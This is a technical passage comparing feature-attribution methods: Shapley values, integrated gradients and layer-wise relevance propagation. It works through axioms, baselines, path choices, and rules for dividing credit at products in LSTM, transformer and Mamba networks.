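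The Shapley value and IG still agree when functions of one input each, such as a³ or sin b, are added to a multilinear function, because any path gives all of a³ to a. Sun and Sundararajan prove that for any other function, the two methods differ for some choice of baseline and input. They can still agree at particular points. For a²b² with a zero baseline, both give each input half of the output. But if a goes from 1 to 2 and b from 0 to 1, the output rises by 4, and the Shapley value gives 1.5 to a and 2.5 to b, while IG gives about 1.17 and 2.83.

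### Powers

The simplest disagreement from a zero baseline is f = a²b. At (3, 2) the output is 18. The output is zero whenever either input is at zero, so the whole 18 is one interaction term and the Shapley value gives 9 to each. For IG,

a receives 3 ∫₀¹ 2(3t)(2t) dt = 36 ∫₀¹ t² dt = 12

b receives 2 ∫₀¹ (3t)² dt = 18 ∫₀¹ t² dt = 6

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two answers by cutting each input into m equal pieces and treating every piece as a player. Each order in which the pieces arrive then traces a staircase from the baseline to the input. As m grows, a random staircase stays closer to the diagonal, because long runs of pieces from one input become rare. In this example, the Shapley values of the pieces of a sum to exactly 12 − 3/m, and those of the pieces of b sum to exactly 6 + 3/m.

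| Pieces per input | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 11.97 | 6.03 |
| Limit (IG) | 12 | 6 |

Symmetry therefore gives 9 and 9 when applied to whole inputs, and 12 and 6 when applied to very small changes in them.

The same calculation works for any monomial, that is, a product of powers such as a²b³. If input i has exponent mᵢ and the baseline is zero, then

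IGᵢ = (mᵢ / the sum of all exponents) × the output

Differentiating with respect to xᵢ brings down a factor mᵢ and lowers the total degree by one. On the straight line, each remaining factor carries a t, and the integral of t raised to (degree − 1) from 0 to 1 is 1/degree, so the share of xᵢ is mᵢ/degree. This is equivalent to splitting the term equally among its factors. For example, a²b is a × a × b, which equals 18 when a = 3 and b = 2. Each factor receives 6, so a receives 12 and b receives 6. In an ordinary Shapley game with three separate inputs at 3, 3 and 2, each input would also receive 6.

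The function 2a + 3b + 4a²b³, which has the same four worths as the running example, now gets a different division. IG splits the joint 4 in the ratio 2:3, giving 1.6 to a and 2.4 to b. The totals are 3.6 and 5.4 instead of the Shapley value's 4 and 5. (The proportional split of the running example gave the same totals, but only because the exponents 2 and 3 happen to match the solo effects.)

The cost example shows how IG treats a mixture of monomials. The cube of a + b is a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³, and at (5, 1) the two middle terms are 75 and 15. They add up to the interaction term, 90, which the Shapley value splits equally, giving each customer 45. IG gives the large customer 50 of the 75 and 5 of the 15, or 55 in total, and gives the small customer the remaining 35. Adding the solo costs of 125 and 1 gives 180 and 36, the same as before.

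Lundstrom and Razaviyayn contrast the Shapley value with integrated gradients (IG) using a product of two inputs, each measured from its baseline, with the first raised to the power 100. When both inputs are 2 above their baselines, the output is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2 = 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives half of this to each input, while IG gives 100/101 to the first and 1/101 to the second. They consider the equal split unsophisticated, given that the formula is known, and IG's split more equitable.

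Whether it is more equitable depends on what the scores should measure. Returning either input to its baseline reduces the output to zero, so by that test the two inputs are equally necessary. But increasing the first input's distance from its baseline by 1% makes the output about 2.7 times as large, while the same change in the second raises it by 1%. IG's shares follow this sensitivity to small proportional changes. For a monomial with a zero baseline, each variable's IG score is the partial derivative at the input point times the variable's value, divided by the monomial's degree. For a²b at (3, 2), derivative times value gives 36 and 18, and dividing by 3 gives 12 and 6.

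A transformer produces powers when one quantity feeds several factors of a product. If we ignore the softmax, an attention head's output contains products of a query, a key and a value. The token that supplies information enters such a product twice, through the key and the value, and the receiving token enters it once, through the query, so the product has the form a²b. IG from a zero baseline gives the supplying token two thirds of the credit for this product, whereas a Shapley game between the two tokens gives it half.

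Counting factors also makes the result depend on which variable we measure. Let u = a², so the same function becomes ub, with u = 9 and b = 2. IG now gives 9 to u and 9 to b, although neither b nor the output has changed. Ward and colleagues point out that the Shapley value does not change under such a non-linear transformation of a feature, because each coalition's worth stays the same. Changes of unit or zero point, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, affect neither method. Someone who uses IG to explain an output by a network's activations must therefore decide whether to measure a quantity before or after the network squares it, which in this example changes b's credit from 6 to 9.

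### Minimum and maximum

IG and the Shapley value can differ even more on interactions that aren't products. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(a, b), the smaller of two inputs, which rises from 0 at a zero baseline to 1 at (1, 3). Along the straight line between those points, a is smaller than b everywhere after the start, so a small increase in a raises the output and a small increase in b doesn't change it. IG therefore gives 1 to a and 0 to b. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have left the baseline.

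IG credits the input that limits the output, while the Shapley value credits both inputs that the output needs. Sundararajan and colleagues write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". IG's attribution can also change abruptly. At (1, 1.01) it gives all the credit to a, and at (1, 0.99) it gives all of it to b, although the output hardly differs.

IG may be undefined when the two inputs are exactly equal. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(a, b) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. The inputs are equal at every point on the straight line from the baseline, and the function has a kink wherever they are equal, so its partial derivatives do not exist there. Sundararajan and colleagues assume in their completeness result that the function is differentiable almost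 everywhere. The maximum meets this condition because the points where a = b form a line with no area. But IG integrates along that line, and the integral needs a derivative at almost every point of the path.

Software still returns IG scores for the maximum of a and b when the two are equal along the whole path, but the scores depend on how the network computes the maximum. Software commonly sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so IG gives all the credit to b if the network computes ReLU(a − b) + b, and all the credit to a if it computes ReLU(b − a) + a. If we replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation with slope 1/2 at zero, each input receives half the credit, as under the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that scores from ever closer softplus approximations converge to the network's own IG scores when the path meets the kinks only at a negligible set of points. Their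 result doesn't cover an exact tie along the whole path. Such a tie is unlikely for measured data, because the two inputs must move in step, but it is easy to produce with inputs coded as 0 and 1.

### Moving the baseline

The equal split of ab depended on both inputs starting from zero. Keep the input at (3, 2) and move the baseline to (1, 1). The change to explain is now 6 − 1 = 5, and

a receives 2 ∫₀¹ (1 + t) dt = 3

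b receives 1 ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 2

The Shapley value gives the same credits because the function is multilinear. Moving a alone raises the output by 2, moving b alone raises it by 1, and the remaining 2 is the interaction term, which both methods still split equally. The two inputs' total credits differ because part of the change no longer requires both inputs to move.

For any product ab, a's score is its own change multiplied by the average of b's old and new values, (a − a₀)(b₀ + b)/2. If b starts at its final value, a receives the whole change. For the attention product that rose from 0.2 to 2.4, the formula gives 1.2 to the weight and 1.0 to the value, the same split as the Shapley method. Inside a network, researchers can choose among several baselines, and the choice affects the split even when the method stays the same.

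The exponent rule applies to the inputs' distances from the baseline, so we can't read the shares off the formula as written unless the baseline is zero. For example, a²b changes by 17 between the baseline (1, 1) and the point (3, 2). In terms of the distances u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the function is (1 + u)²(1 + v), whose joint part is 2uv + u²v. Both terms equal 4 at this point. IG splits the first equally and the second in the ratio 2:1, so a receives about 4.67 of the joint 8 and b about 3.33. Over the whole change, IG gives a about 12.67 and b about 4.33, while the Shapley value gives them 12 and 5. The two methods differ much more with a zero baseline, where IG gives 12 and 6 and the Shapley value gives 9 and 9.

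### The points each method visits

The two methods also evaluate the network on different inputs. The Shapley value uses inputs that mix actual and baseline values. If the baseline is a black image, these are pictures with some pixels blacked out, whereas IG uses the whole picture at different levels of brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data and so distort the scores. They also object to the amount of computation, since a picture of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and following even one order of arrival takes 10,000 runs of the network.

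Ward and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the points where a method evaluates the model. They trained a classifier built from decision trees on 600 generated points with two features, in two clusters around (0, 0) and (1, 1). They then explained its predictions for 20 points on the line through the clusters, averaging over the 600 training points as baselines. The Shapley value and a version of IG adapted to decision trees both gave the two features nearly equal credit. Next they kept the same baselines but added training points spread evenly over the whole area, which reflected an asymmetry in the true class boundary away from the clusters. With 100 extra points, the Shapley value gave the first feature more than twice the credit of the second at some of the explained points, and with 200, up to six times. The scores from the IG version, which follows straight lines, changed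 much less.

The Shapley scores changed because the classifier had changed near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the paths along the edges pass but the straight line mostly does not. This sensitivity is useful if the explanation concerns what would happen when one feature changes and the other does not, but it is a defect if no realistic input lies in those regions. The straight line can also pass through unrealistic inputs. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the baseline, which corresponds to no word, and the points between it and a real word's vector need not correspond to words either. Ward and colleagues prefer the straight line when there is no more meaningful path, because it usually stays closer to the data. They recommend the Shapley value when features switch all at once.

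## Do the axioms single out integrated gradients?

The Shapley value and integrated gradients (IG) share most of their axioms but divide a²b differently. A proof that some acceptable set of axioms allows only one of them would settle the choice, and Sundararajan and colleagues claimed such a proof for IG in 2017. They turned to axioms after looking for an experiment that could rank attribution methods, because none of the tests they considered could distinguish a fault in the method from a fault in the network or from the effect of feeding the network unnatural inputs.

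The argument that the axioms single out integrated gradients (IG) has two steps. The first is that only path methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (networks that compute the same function must receive the same scores). The second is that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike, which leaves only IG. Later papers found a counterexample to each step and repaired both by adding axioms.

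### Paths that double back

The first step relies on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Friedman assumes that the cost is a smooth function of the customers' orders, that it is zero when there are no orders, that a larger order never lowers it, and that no customer's share is negative. Under these assumptions, a sharing rule satisfies efficiency, additivity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. On a monotone path, each input moves only toward its final value. The theorem has to include averages because any average of two path methods that satisfy the axioms also satisfies them.

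Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that these assumptions need not hold for a network. Its output can fall when an input rises, so some scores have to be negative. Once the axioms allow negative scores, they also allow paths that double back.

Their counterexample is the product ab with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). Raising b on the first leg has no effect because a is 0. On the second leg a rises while b is 1, so a receives 1. On the third leg b falls to 0 while a is 1, so b receives −1. The two scores add up to the change in output, which is 0, and the method satisfies linearity and dummy, as every path method does. Because b is 0 in both the baseline and the input, a monotone path would keep it at 0 throughout and give both a and b a score of 0. No average of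 monotone path methods can therefore produce 1 and −1, so Friedman's conclusion does not carry over to networks.

Lundstrom and colleagues also consider paths that circle the unit square before following the straight line to (1, 1). Each clockwise circuit adds 1 to a's score for ab and subtracts 1 from b's. For the running example's joint term, 4ab, one circuit changes the split from 2 and 2 to 6 and −2, and ten circuits change it to 42 and −38. All these splits satisfy the four axioms.

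Lundstrom and colleagues exclude them by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values toward their actual values, no input may receive a negative score. The only methods left are then averages of monotone path methods, as in Friedman's theorem.

The proof first shifts and reflects the axes so that the baseline is zero and every input increases. A smooth function on a bounded region can fall only at a limited rate, so adding a steep enough linear function, such as 10a + 10b, gives a sum that rises everywhere. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. Efficiency, dummy and linearity fix the linear part's scores at 10 times each input's change, so we can subtract those scores to get the scores of the original function. The result extends to networks with ReLU or max units if almost all the paths in the average meet the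 kinks only at a negligible set of points.

Non-decreasing positivity is easy to accept for a network's inputs but harder for its internal neurons. Lundstrom and colleagues discuss conductance, a score for neurons that moves the inputs along the straight line and credits each neuron with the output change that passes through it. The neurons' values need not change monotonically along this line. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, one neuron computes x, another computes 4x(1 − x), and the output is their product. The second neuron rises to 1 and falls back to 0. Conductance gives the first neuron 2/3 and the second −2/3. Non-decreasing positivity forbids the negative score because a product of non-negative numbers never falls when a factor rises. The online post *Interpretability* justifies IG for a layer's activations using Friedman's theorem and an axiom about changes of coordinates, so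 its argument also depends on excluding paths that double back.

### Symmetry and units

For the second step, Sundararajan and colleagues define symmetry to mean that two inputs must receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal baseline values and equal actual values. Lerma and Lucas showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) that paths other than the straight line also meet this condition. The condition does not restrict the path when the two inputs differ in their baseline or actual values.

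Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a formula for such a path. At time t, an input that changes by d has completed a fraction t^(d²) of that change. Two inputs with equal changes always complete the same fraction, so the method satisfies symmetry. For the function ab with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1/2), a equals t and b equals half of t^(1/4), so partway along the path b has completed a larger fraction of its change than a has. The output is 0.5, of which a receives 0.4 and b receives 0.1, whereas IG gives 0.25 to each.

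Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would not give up the straight line without a justification. But curved paths are also used in practice. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method that adapts its path to the network to reduce noise in the scores, and proves that the method preserves symmetry by showing that symmetric inputs stay equal along the path. Because the path depends on the function, the scores for a sum of two functions need not equal the sum of their scores, so the method is generally not linear.

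Even a stronger symmetry axiom does not single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider one that also covers inputs with unequal values. It requires that swapping the values of two interchangeable inputs, in both the baseline and the input point, swaps their scores. They then define a method that equals IG except from (1, 0) to (2, 1) and from (0, 1) to (1, 2). In the first case, it moves a first and then b, so for the function ab it gives 0 to a and 2 to b, where IG gives 0.5 and 1.5. In the second case, it moves b first, which swaps the two scores, so the method also satisfies the stronger axiom.

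Affine scale invariance is the axiom that singles out integrated gradients. It requires the scores to stay the same when we change an input's unit or zero point and adjust the function to match. The curved path above violates this axiom. If we measure b in units half as large, its actual value changes from 1/2 to 1, and the scores for the same product change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

Under scale invariance, every path is a stretched copy of one path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). Suppose this path is monotone but not straight. Then some input a exceeds another input b over a stretch of the path that starts with both equal to r and ends with both equal to s. Take the function that clips a and b to the range from r to s, subtracts r from each, and multiplies the results. This function is symmetric in a and b, and its output changes only while both are between r and s. There, the path stays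 on one side of the diagonal of the square from (r, r) to (s, s), so it divides the square into two unequal areas. These areas are the shares of the output attributed to a and b, and b receives the larger one. This contradicts symmetry, so the path must be straight.

Scale invariance does not remove the need to assume that the path is monotone, because rescaling the inputs stretches a loop without removing it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of ab² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with a path that circles the unit square anticlockwise and then follows the straight line to (1, 1). This path satisfies scale invariance and gives −2/3 to a and 5/3 to b.

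### Why the Shapley value remains

The argument about the diagonal applies to one path at a time. In an average over several paths, a path and its mirror image across the diagonal can balance each other. The Shapley value is an average over the n! paths that switch the inputs one by one, and it satisfies all the axioms introduced so far. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017. Their theorem excludes the Shapley value only because the theorem is limited to single paths, and they justify preferring a single path mainly on the grounds that using many takes more computation.

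The axioms narrow the possibilities. For a²b at (3, 2) with a zero baseline, the function is 18p²q, where p and q are the fractions of the way that a and b have moved. Applying symmetry to p²q + pq² shows that a's score for p²q must equal b's score for pq². So a's score for the original function is 18 times the average, over the paths, of the integral of pq with respect to p + q. For any value of p + q, the product pq is largest when p = q, as on the straight line, and smallest when one input has moved as far as possible before the other, as on the edges. Therefore a's score must lie between 9, which the edges give, and 12, which the straight line gives, out of a total of 18.

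IG and the Shapley value therefore give the two most extreme splits that the shared axioms allow for this function. The axioms also allow every split in between, including the scores of 10.5 and 7.5 that come from cutting each input into two pieces. For ab, they allow only the equal split. To choose one split of a²b without simply requiring a single path, we need another axiom, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn examine three.

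### Proportionality

Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. IG is the only attribution method, even among those that average over paths, that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, efficiency, scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.

The axiom applies directly to (a + b)³ but not to a²b, which is not a function of the sum. We can still extract the division of a²b from it. Let both inputs be 1, and write A(f) for a's score on a function f. For any positive s and t, the function (sa + tb)³ depends only on the sum of sa and tb. Scale invariance lets us treat sa and tb as the inputs, so a must receive the fraction s/(s + t) of the output (s + t)³:

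s(s + t)² = s³ + 2s²t + st²

If we expand the cube instead, linearity gives a's score as

s³A(a³) + 3s²t A(a²b) + 3st² A(ab²) + t³A(b³)

The two expressions agree for all s and t only if A(a³) = 1, A(a²b) = 2/3, A(ab²) = 1/3 and A(b³) = 0. At (3, 2), a²b equals 18, so a receives 12 and b receives 6. Squaring the sum instead of cubing it gives A(ab) = 1/2.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the axiom with investors who put money into a common fund. If the return depends only on the total invested, each investor should be paid in proportion to their stake. They concede that proportionality seems more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning. Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier used it in a uniqueness claim for IG, but Lundstrom and colleagues found that the proof of that claim also wrongly assumed non-negative shares.

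Proportionality can also be defended inside networks, because a neuron adds up contributions and applies a function to the total, so a unit of one contribution has the same effect as a unit of any other. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(u + v − 3) and receives u = 3 and v = 1. Its output is 1, and proportionality gives 0.75 to u and 0.25 to v. The Shapley value gives each 0.5, because neither contribution activates the neuron alone. But this argument doesn't apply to an attention weight and the value it multiplies, because they are not added together. The proportionality axiom covers their product only because linearity lets us isolate one term in the expansion of a power, even if the network never computes that power.

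### Symmetric monotonicity

Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change, meaning an input's score divided by its distance from the baseline. If one function's rate of change with input i is never greater than another function's rate of change with input j, then i's score per unit in the first function must not exceed j's in the second. An input that stays at its baseline value must receive zero. Young used this condition in 1985 to characterise the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs. Integrated gradients is the only method for smooth functions that satisfies symmetric monotonicity, efficiency, linearity and dummy, without a separate scale axiom.

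The rate of change of a²b with respect to b is a², which is also the rate of change of a³/3 with respect to a. At (3, 2), a³/3 equals 9. Because a³/3 depends only on a, efficiency and dummy give a the full 9, or 3 per unit. Under the axiom, b's score in a²b must also be 3 per unit, or 6 in total, which leaves 12 of the output of 18 for a. For ab, the matching function is a²/2, which equals 4.5, or 1.5 per unit of a, so b receives 3 of the 6. The Shapley value violates the axiom because it gives b a score of 9 for a²b, or 4.5 per unit.

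Comparing an input only with itself across networks has a clear rationale outside economics. If one network responds more strongly to an input than another does at every point, the input should not get a lower score in the first network. The Shapley value also meets this condition, because each marginal contribution is the integral of the network's rate of response to that input. The comparison between different inputs excludes it. Comparing scores per unit makes sense for two pixels, which share a scale of brightness, but it is less clear why one unit of an attention weight between 0 and 1 should count as the same amount as one unit of an entry in a value vector.

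### Splitting by exponents

The remaining characterisation takes IG's exponent rule for dividing monomials as an axiom, so it assumes the 2:1 split of a²b and the equal split of ab. A continuity axiom extends the rule to other smooth functions by requiring the scores of a function's Taylor polynomials around the baseline to converge to the function's own scores as their degree increases.

The continuity axiom works only where the approximations converge. For the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) with a zero baseline, the approximations diverge once x is greater than about 3.14. Because this function has only one input, IG gives that input the whole change in output, so its scores for these approximations diverge too.

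Where the approximations do converge, the continuity axiom does not favour IG over the Shapley value. If we replace the exponent rule with an equal split among the inputs in each monomial, the same construction yields the Shapley value, because monomials with exactly the same inputs add up to that group's dividend. The two methods therefore differ only in how they split each monomial. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the exponent rule by counting how often the formula multiplies by each input. This count does not involve costs, but it depends on the choice of variable, as the substitution u = a² showed.

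### Products of separate inputs

Sun and Sundararajan pointed out in 2011 that a theorem about all functions may not single out a method for a particular function. Someone explaining a known function only needs to know whether two methods that satisfy the axioms can disagree on that function. Sun and Sundararajan therefore looked for uniqueness within a narrow class, the multilinear functions.

Within this class, exactly one method satisfies additivity, dummy, scale invariance, anonymity (relabelling the inputs relabels the scores) and a sign condition similar to non-decreasing positivity. The result still holds if we add functions that each depend on one input. IG and the Shapley value both satisfy these axioms, which also explains why they agree on these functions.

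The proof shows that without anonymity, the methods that satisfy the remaining axioms are exactly the averages over orders of arrival. For a multilinear function, even a curved path gives the same scores as such an average. The path b = 2(a/3)² from the previous section split the product ab at (3, 2) into 2 for a and 4 for b. Moving a first two thirds of the time and b first one third of the time gives the same split. Anonymity then requires all orders to have equal weight. Sun and Sundararajan also give an algorithm that avoids listing the orders. For each term of the function, its number of steps grows with the square of the number of inputs.

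If we treat an attention weight and a value as separate inputs, their product is multilinear, so the choice between IG and the Shapley value makes no difference. The axioms still say nothing about which quantities to treat as inputs. Sun and Sundararajan illustrate the difficulty with an advertiser who pays for clicks on two kinds of advertisement:

| | Search price | Search clicks | Content price | Content clicks |
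|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 |
| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 |

Advertising spending rises from $101 to $400. The price per click doubles for both kinds of advertisement, but the average price falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents because most clicks now come from the cheaper kind. If the inputs are the average price and the total number of clicks, the method gives about −$2,397 to price and $2,696 to clicks. If each kind of advertisement has its own price and click inputs, the prices together receive $150.50 and the clicks $148.50. Both divisions add up to the $299 increase, and each is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its choice of inputs. Sun and Sundararajan find the separate calculation more meaningful, a judgement that draws on knowledge of advertising.

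### Axioms that favour the Shapley value

A uniqueness theorem proves that only one method satisfies its axioms for every function in a stated class. Supporters of the Shapley value can cite one too. Sun and Sundararajan report a theorem that Friedman and Hervé Moulin proved for cost sharing in 1999. Its main condition is that if a function never falls as an input rises, raising that input's actual value must not lower the input's score.

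IG violates this condition for min(a, b), where it credits only the smaller input. With a at 1 and a zero baseline, raising b from 0.99 to 1.01 lowers b's IG score from 0.99 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.495 to 0.5. In cost sharing, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies this condition together with additivity, dummy, anonymity, scale invariance and a continuity condition at zero. Sun and Sundararajan suspect that the same theorem holds for attribution, but they do not prove it.

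| Condition | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, linearity, dummy, implementation invariance | Yes | Yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a single path | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | Yes | No |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Yes | No |
| Shares in proportion to exponents | Yes | No |
| Raising an input never lowers its score if the function never falls in that input | No | Yes |
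| Scores unchanged by non-linear rescaling of an input | No | Yes |

The last two conditions can be justified outside cost sharing at least as plainly as proportionality can. A user may reasonably expect that strengthening an input won't lower its credit if that input never reduces the output, and may not want a score to depend on whether a quantity is recorded before or after squaring. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it unlikely that a single attribution method is best. No cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and they expect that properties suited to other contexts would exclude IG and favour a different method.

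## How do layer-by-layer decompositions split a product, and which rule does best in tests?

The axioms discussed so far apply to the scores for a whole network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead fixes a rule for each type of layer and applies these rules one after another to score the inputs. For products, researchers have used at least four rules, including the equal split that Shapley's axioms require when both factors start from zero.

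### Passing credit backward

LRP sets the output's relevance equal to its value, then passes this relevance back one layer at a time to the inputs. Each neuron must pass on as much relevance as it received, a requirement called conservation. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare it to Kirchhoff's first law, under which as much electric current leaves a junction as enters it. If every layer conserves relevance, the input scores add up to the output, so the method satisfies the efficiency axiom. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

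A neuron that adds up weighted inputs passes relevance to them in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which makes the denominator tiny and the scores huge. Programs therefore add a small number ε to the denominator. Both ε and the neuron's constant term (its bias) absorb some of the relevance. An activation function with a single input passes all its relevance to that input. Since the rule measures contributions from zero, LRP has an implicit baseline of zero at such layers.

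In the running example, 2a + 3b + 4ab with both inputs at 1, the last step adds 2, 3 and 4 to get 9. LRP divides the relevance of 9 into the same three amounts. The 2 goes to a and the 3 goes to b, but the 4 comes from multiplying a and b, and the rule for sums doesn't apply to multiplication.

One way to continue is to multiply each input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. For layers that only add weighted inputs, this "gradient times input" gives the same scores as the rule for sums with ε = 0, as Arras and colleagues proved in their 2025 comparison of decomposition methods. At a product ab, however, the gradient with respect to a is b and the gradient with respect to b is a, so each input's score is the full ab and the total is twice the product. In the running example the scores are 6 and 7, the same as with leave-one-out.

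The error compounds when products follow one another. A network that squares its input three times in a row computes x⁸, and gradient times input assigns x eight times the output because each squaring doubles the relevance. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) derive the same doubling in *MambaLRP* for a gate and a signal that both depend on one input x. If each factor is locally proportional to x, the gradient of their product has two terms, and each term multiplied by x returns the full relevance of the product.

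### Four rules for a gate and a signal

Arras and colleagues studied the problem in 2019 using LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time and keep information in memory cells. An LSTM multiplies a signal, tanh(z_s), by a gate, sigm(z_g), where z_s and z_g are weighted sums of inputs. The sigmoid function, sigm, outputs a number between 0 and 1, and tanh outputs a number between −1 and 1.

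Suppose z_g = 1 and z_s = 2, so the gate is 0.73, the signal is 0.96 and their product is 0.70. Suppose also that the layers above have given this product a relevance of R = 6, which can differ from the product's value because later layers rescale it. The last two columns show how each rule divides the 6, first for these values and then with z_s changed to −2.

| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | z_g = 1, z_s = 2 | z_g = 1, z_s = −2 |
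|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (LRP-half) | R/2 | R/2 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Signal takes all (LRP-all) | 0 | R | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Proportional (LRP-prop) | R z_g/(z_g + z_s) | R z_s/(z_g + z_s) | 2 and 4 | −6 and 12 |
| Proportional to absolute values (LRP-abs) | as above, with absolute values | as above, with absolute values | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule uses the formula for sums, although this layer never adds z_g and z_s. When the two have opposite signs, its shares can exceed the relevance available, and when they cancel exactly, the rule is undefined. Taking absolute values fixes both problems, but the gate's share still doesn't reflect how open the gate is. A half-open gate (z_g = 0) receives nothing, while an almost closed one (z_g = −5, gate value 0.007) receives 5/7 of the relevance if z_s = 2.

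### Halving or stopping a gradient

Software can apply the equal split and the signal-takes-all rule without computing relevance at every layer. It changes how the network calculates its gradients and then uses gradient times input as usual. Let square brackets mark a quantity that the software treats as a constant when it takes gradients. For a product of a gate g and a signal s, the replacements are

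signal takes all: [g] · s

equal split: ½ g · s + [½ g · s]

Both expressions still equal g · s, so the network's output doesn't change. In the first, the gradient is zero with respect to g and g with respect to s, so the signal's score is the whole product. In the second, only half of the product responds to changes in g and s, so each factor scores half of it. For an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 3, ordinary gradient times input gives 2.4 to each. Stopping the gradient at the weight gives 0 to the weight and 2.4 to the value, and halving gives 1.2 to each.

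Arras and colleagues prove that these modifications reproduce the corresponding LRP rules. For the transformer method AttnLRP, their implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an earlier program that computes relevance explicitly.

Stopping the gradient also shows that the signal-takes-all rule treats the gate as a coefficient fixed at its present value. For a single product, the rule therefore gives the same split as the Shapley value and integrated gradients (IG) when the signal's baseline is zero and the gate's baseline is its present value. With a baseline of zero for both, these methods give the equal split. The choice between the two rules depends on whether explaining the output includes explaining why the gate is open.

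### The Taylor derivations

The informal argument for signal-takes-all is that the designers of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. Arras and colleagues support the rule with a derivation from deep Taylor decomposition, which treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons below it. The method expands this function around a reference point where the relevance is zero and uses the first-order terms as the shares.

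For the LSTM product, the relevance is modeled as c · sigm(z_g) · tanh(z_s), where c is a constant. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the relevance is zero only when z_s = 0. The nearest such point to (z_g, z_s) is (z_g, 0), which serves as the reference point. The gate's term is the difference between z_g and its reference value, times a derivative. Since z_g is the same at both points, this term is zero. The signal's term is c · sigm(z_g) · z_s.

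The first-order term equals the relevance exactly if the signal passes through unchanged or through a ReLU, but it can be far off with tanh. For z_s = 2, it replaces tanh(2) = 0.96 with 2, which turns the relevance of 6 into about 12.4. The rule still assigns 6 to the signal, so for a standard LSTM the derivation supports giving nothing to the gate but not the amount given to the signal.

The result also depends on describing the gate by z_g. If we instead use the gate's value, 0.73, and allow it to be zero, the nearest zero of the product 0.73 × 0.96 has the gate at 0 and the signal still at 0.96. The same expansion then assigns all the relevance to the gate. So the derivation assigns relevance to the signal because a sigmoid gate can't reach zero, which isn't a general property of products.

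In the 2019 comparison, the equal split has no deep Taylor derivation, but *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives it within the same framework. Its "uniform rule" gives each of N multiplied factors 1/N of the relevance. The paper derives the rule in two ways, the first of which explicitly uses the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

The second route is a Taylor expansion at the actual input instead of at a zero of the function. For ab, the first-order terms give each factor ab, which is gradient times input again. These terms sum to 2ab, so the expansion includes a constant of −ab. Dividing this constant equally between the factors leaves each with ab/2. With N factors, the constant is −(N − 1) times the product, and dividing it equally leaves each factor with 1/N of the product. The equal shares thus depend on dividing the constant equally, much as Shapley's proof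 depends on symmetry.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they expand around different points. But the framework doesn't specify which point to use, so we can't use a deep Taylor derivation to choose between the rules, just as we can't use IG to choose its baseline.

### What transformer and Mamba methods use

In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues extended LRP to transformers by treating attention weights as constants. They had found that gradient times input breaks conservation in attention heads and in normalisation layers. With fixed weights pᵢⱼ, a head just adds up weighted inputs xᵢ, so the rule for sums applies:

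R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢ pᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖ pₖⱼ) R(yⱼ)

*XAI for Transformers* applies the signal-takes-all rule to attention, with the attention weight as the gate, so the query and key receive no credit. It also holds the divisor in normalisation layers constant.

AttnLRP splits the relevance of each attention product equally between the weight and the value. The output of a head is a sum of these products, so the method first divides the head's relevance among them in proportion to their size. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 3 and 1. The output is 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6. If the relevance is also 2.6, the weight and the value each receive 1.2 for the first token and 0.1 for the second.

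The weights' half must then pass back through the softmax to each token's raw score xᵢ, which comes from the query and key. For this step Achtibat and colleagues use

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

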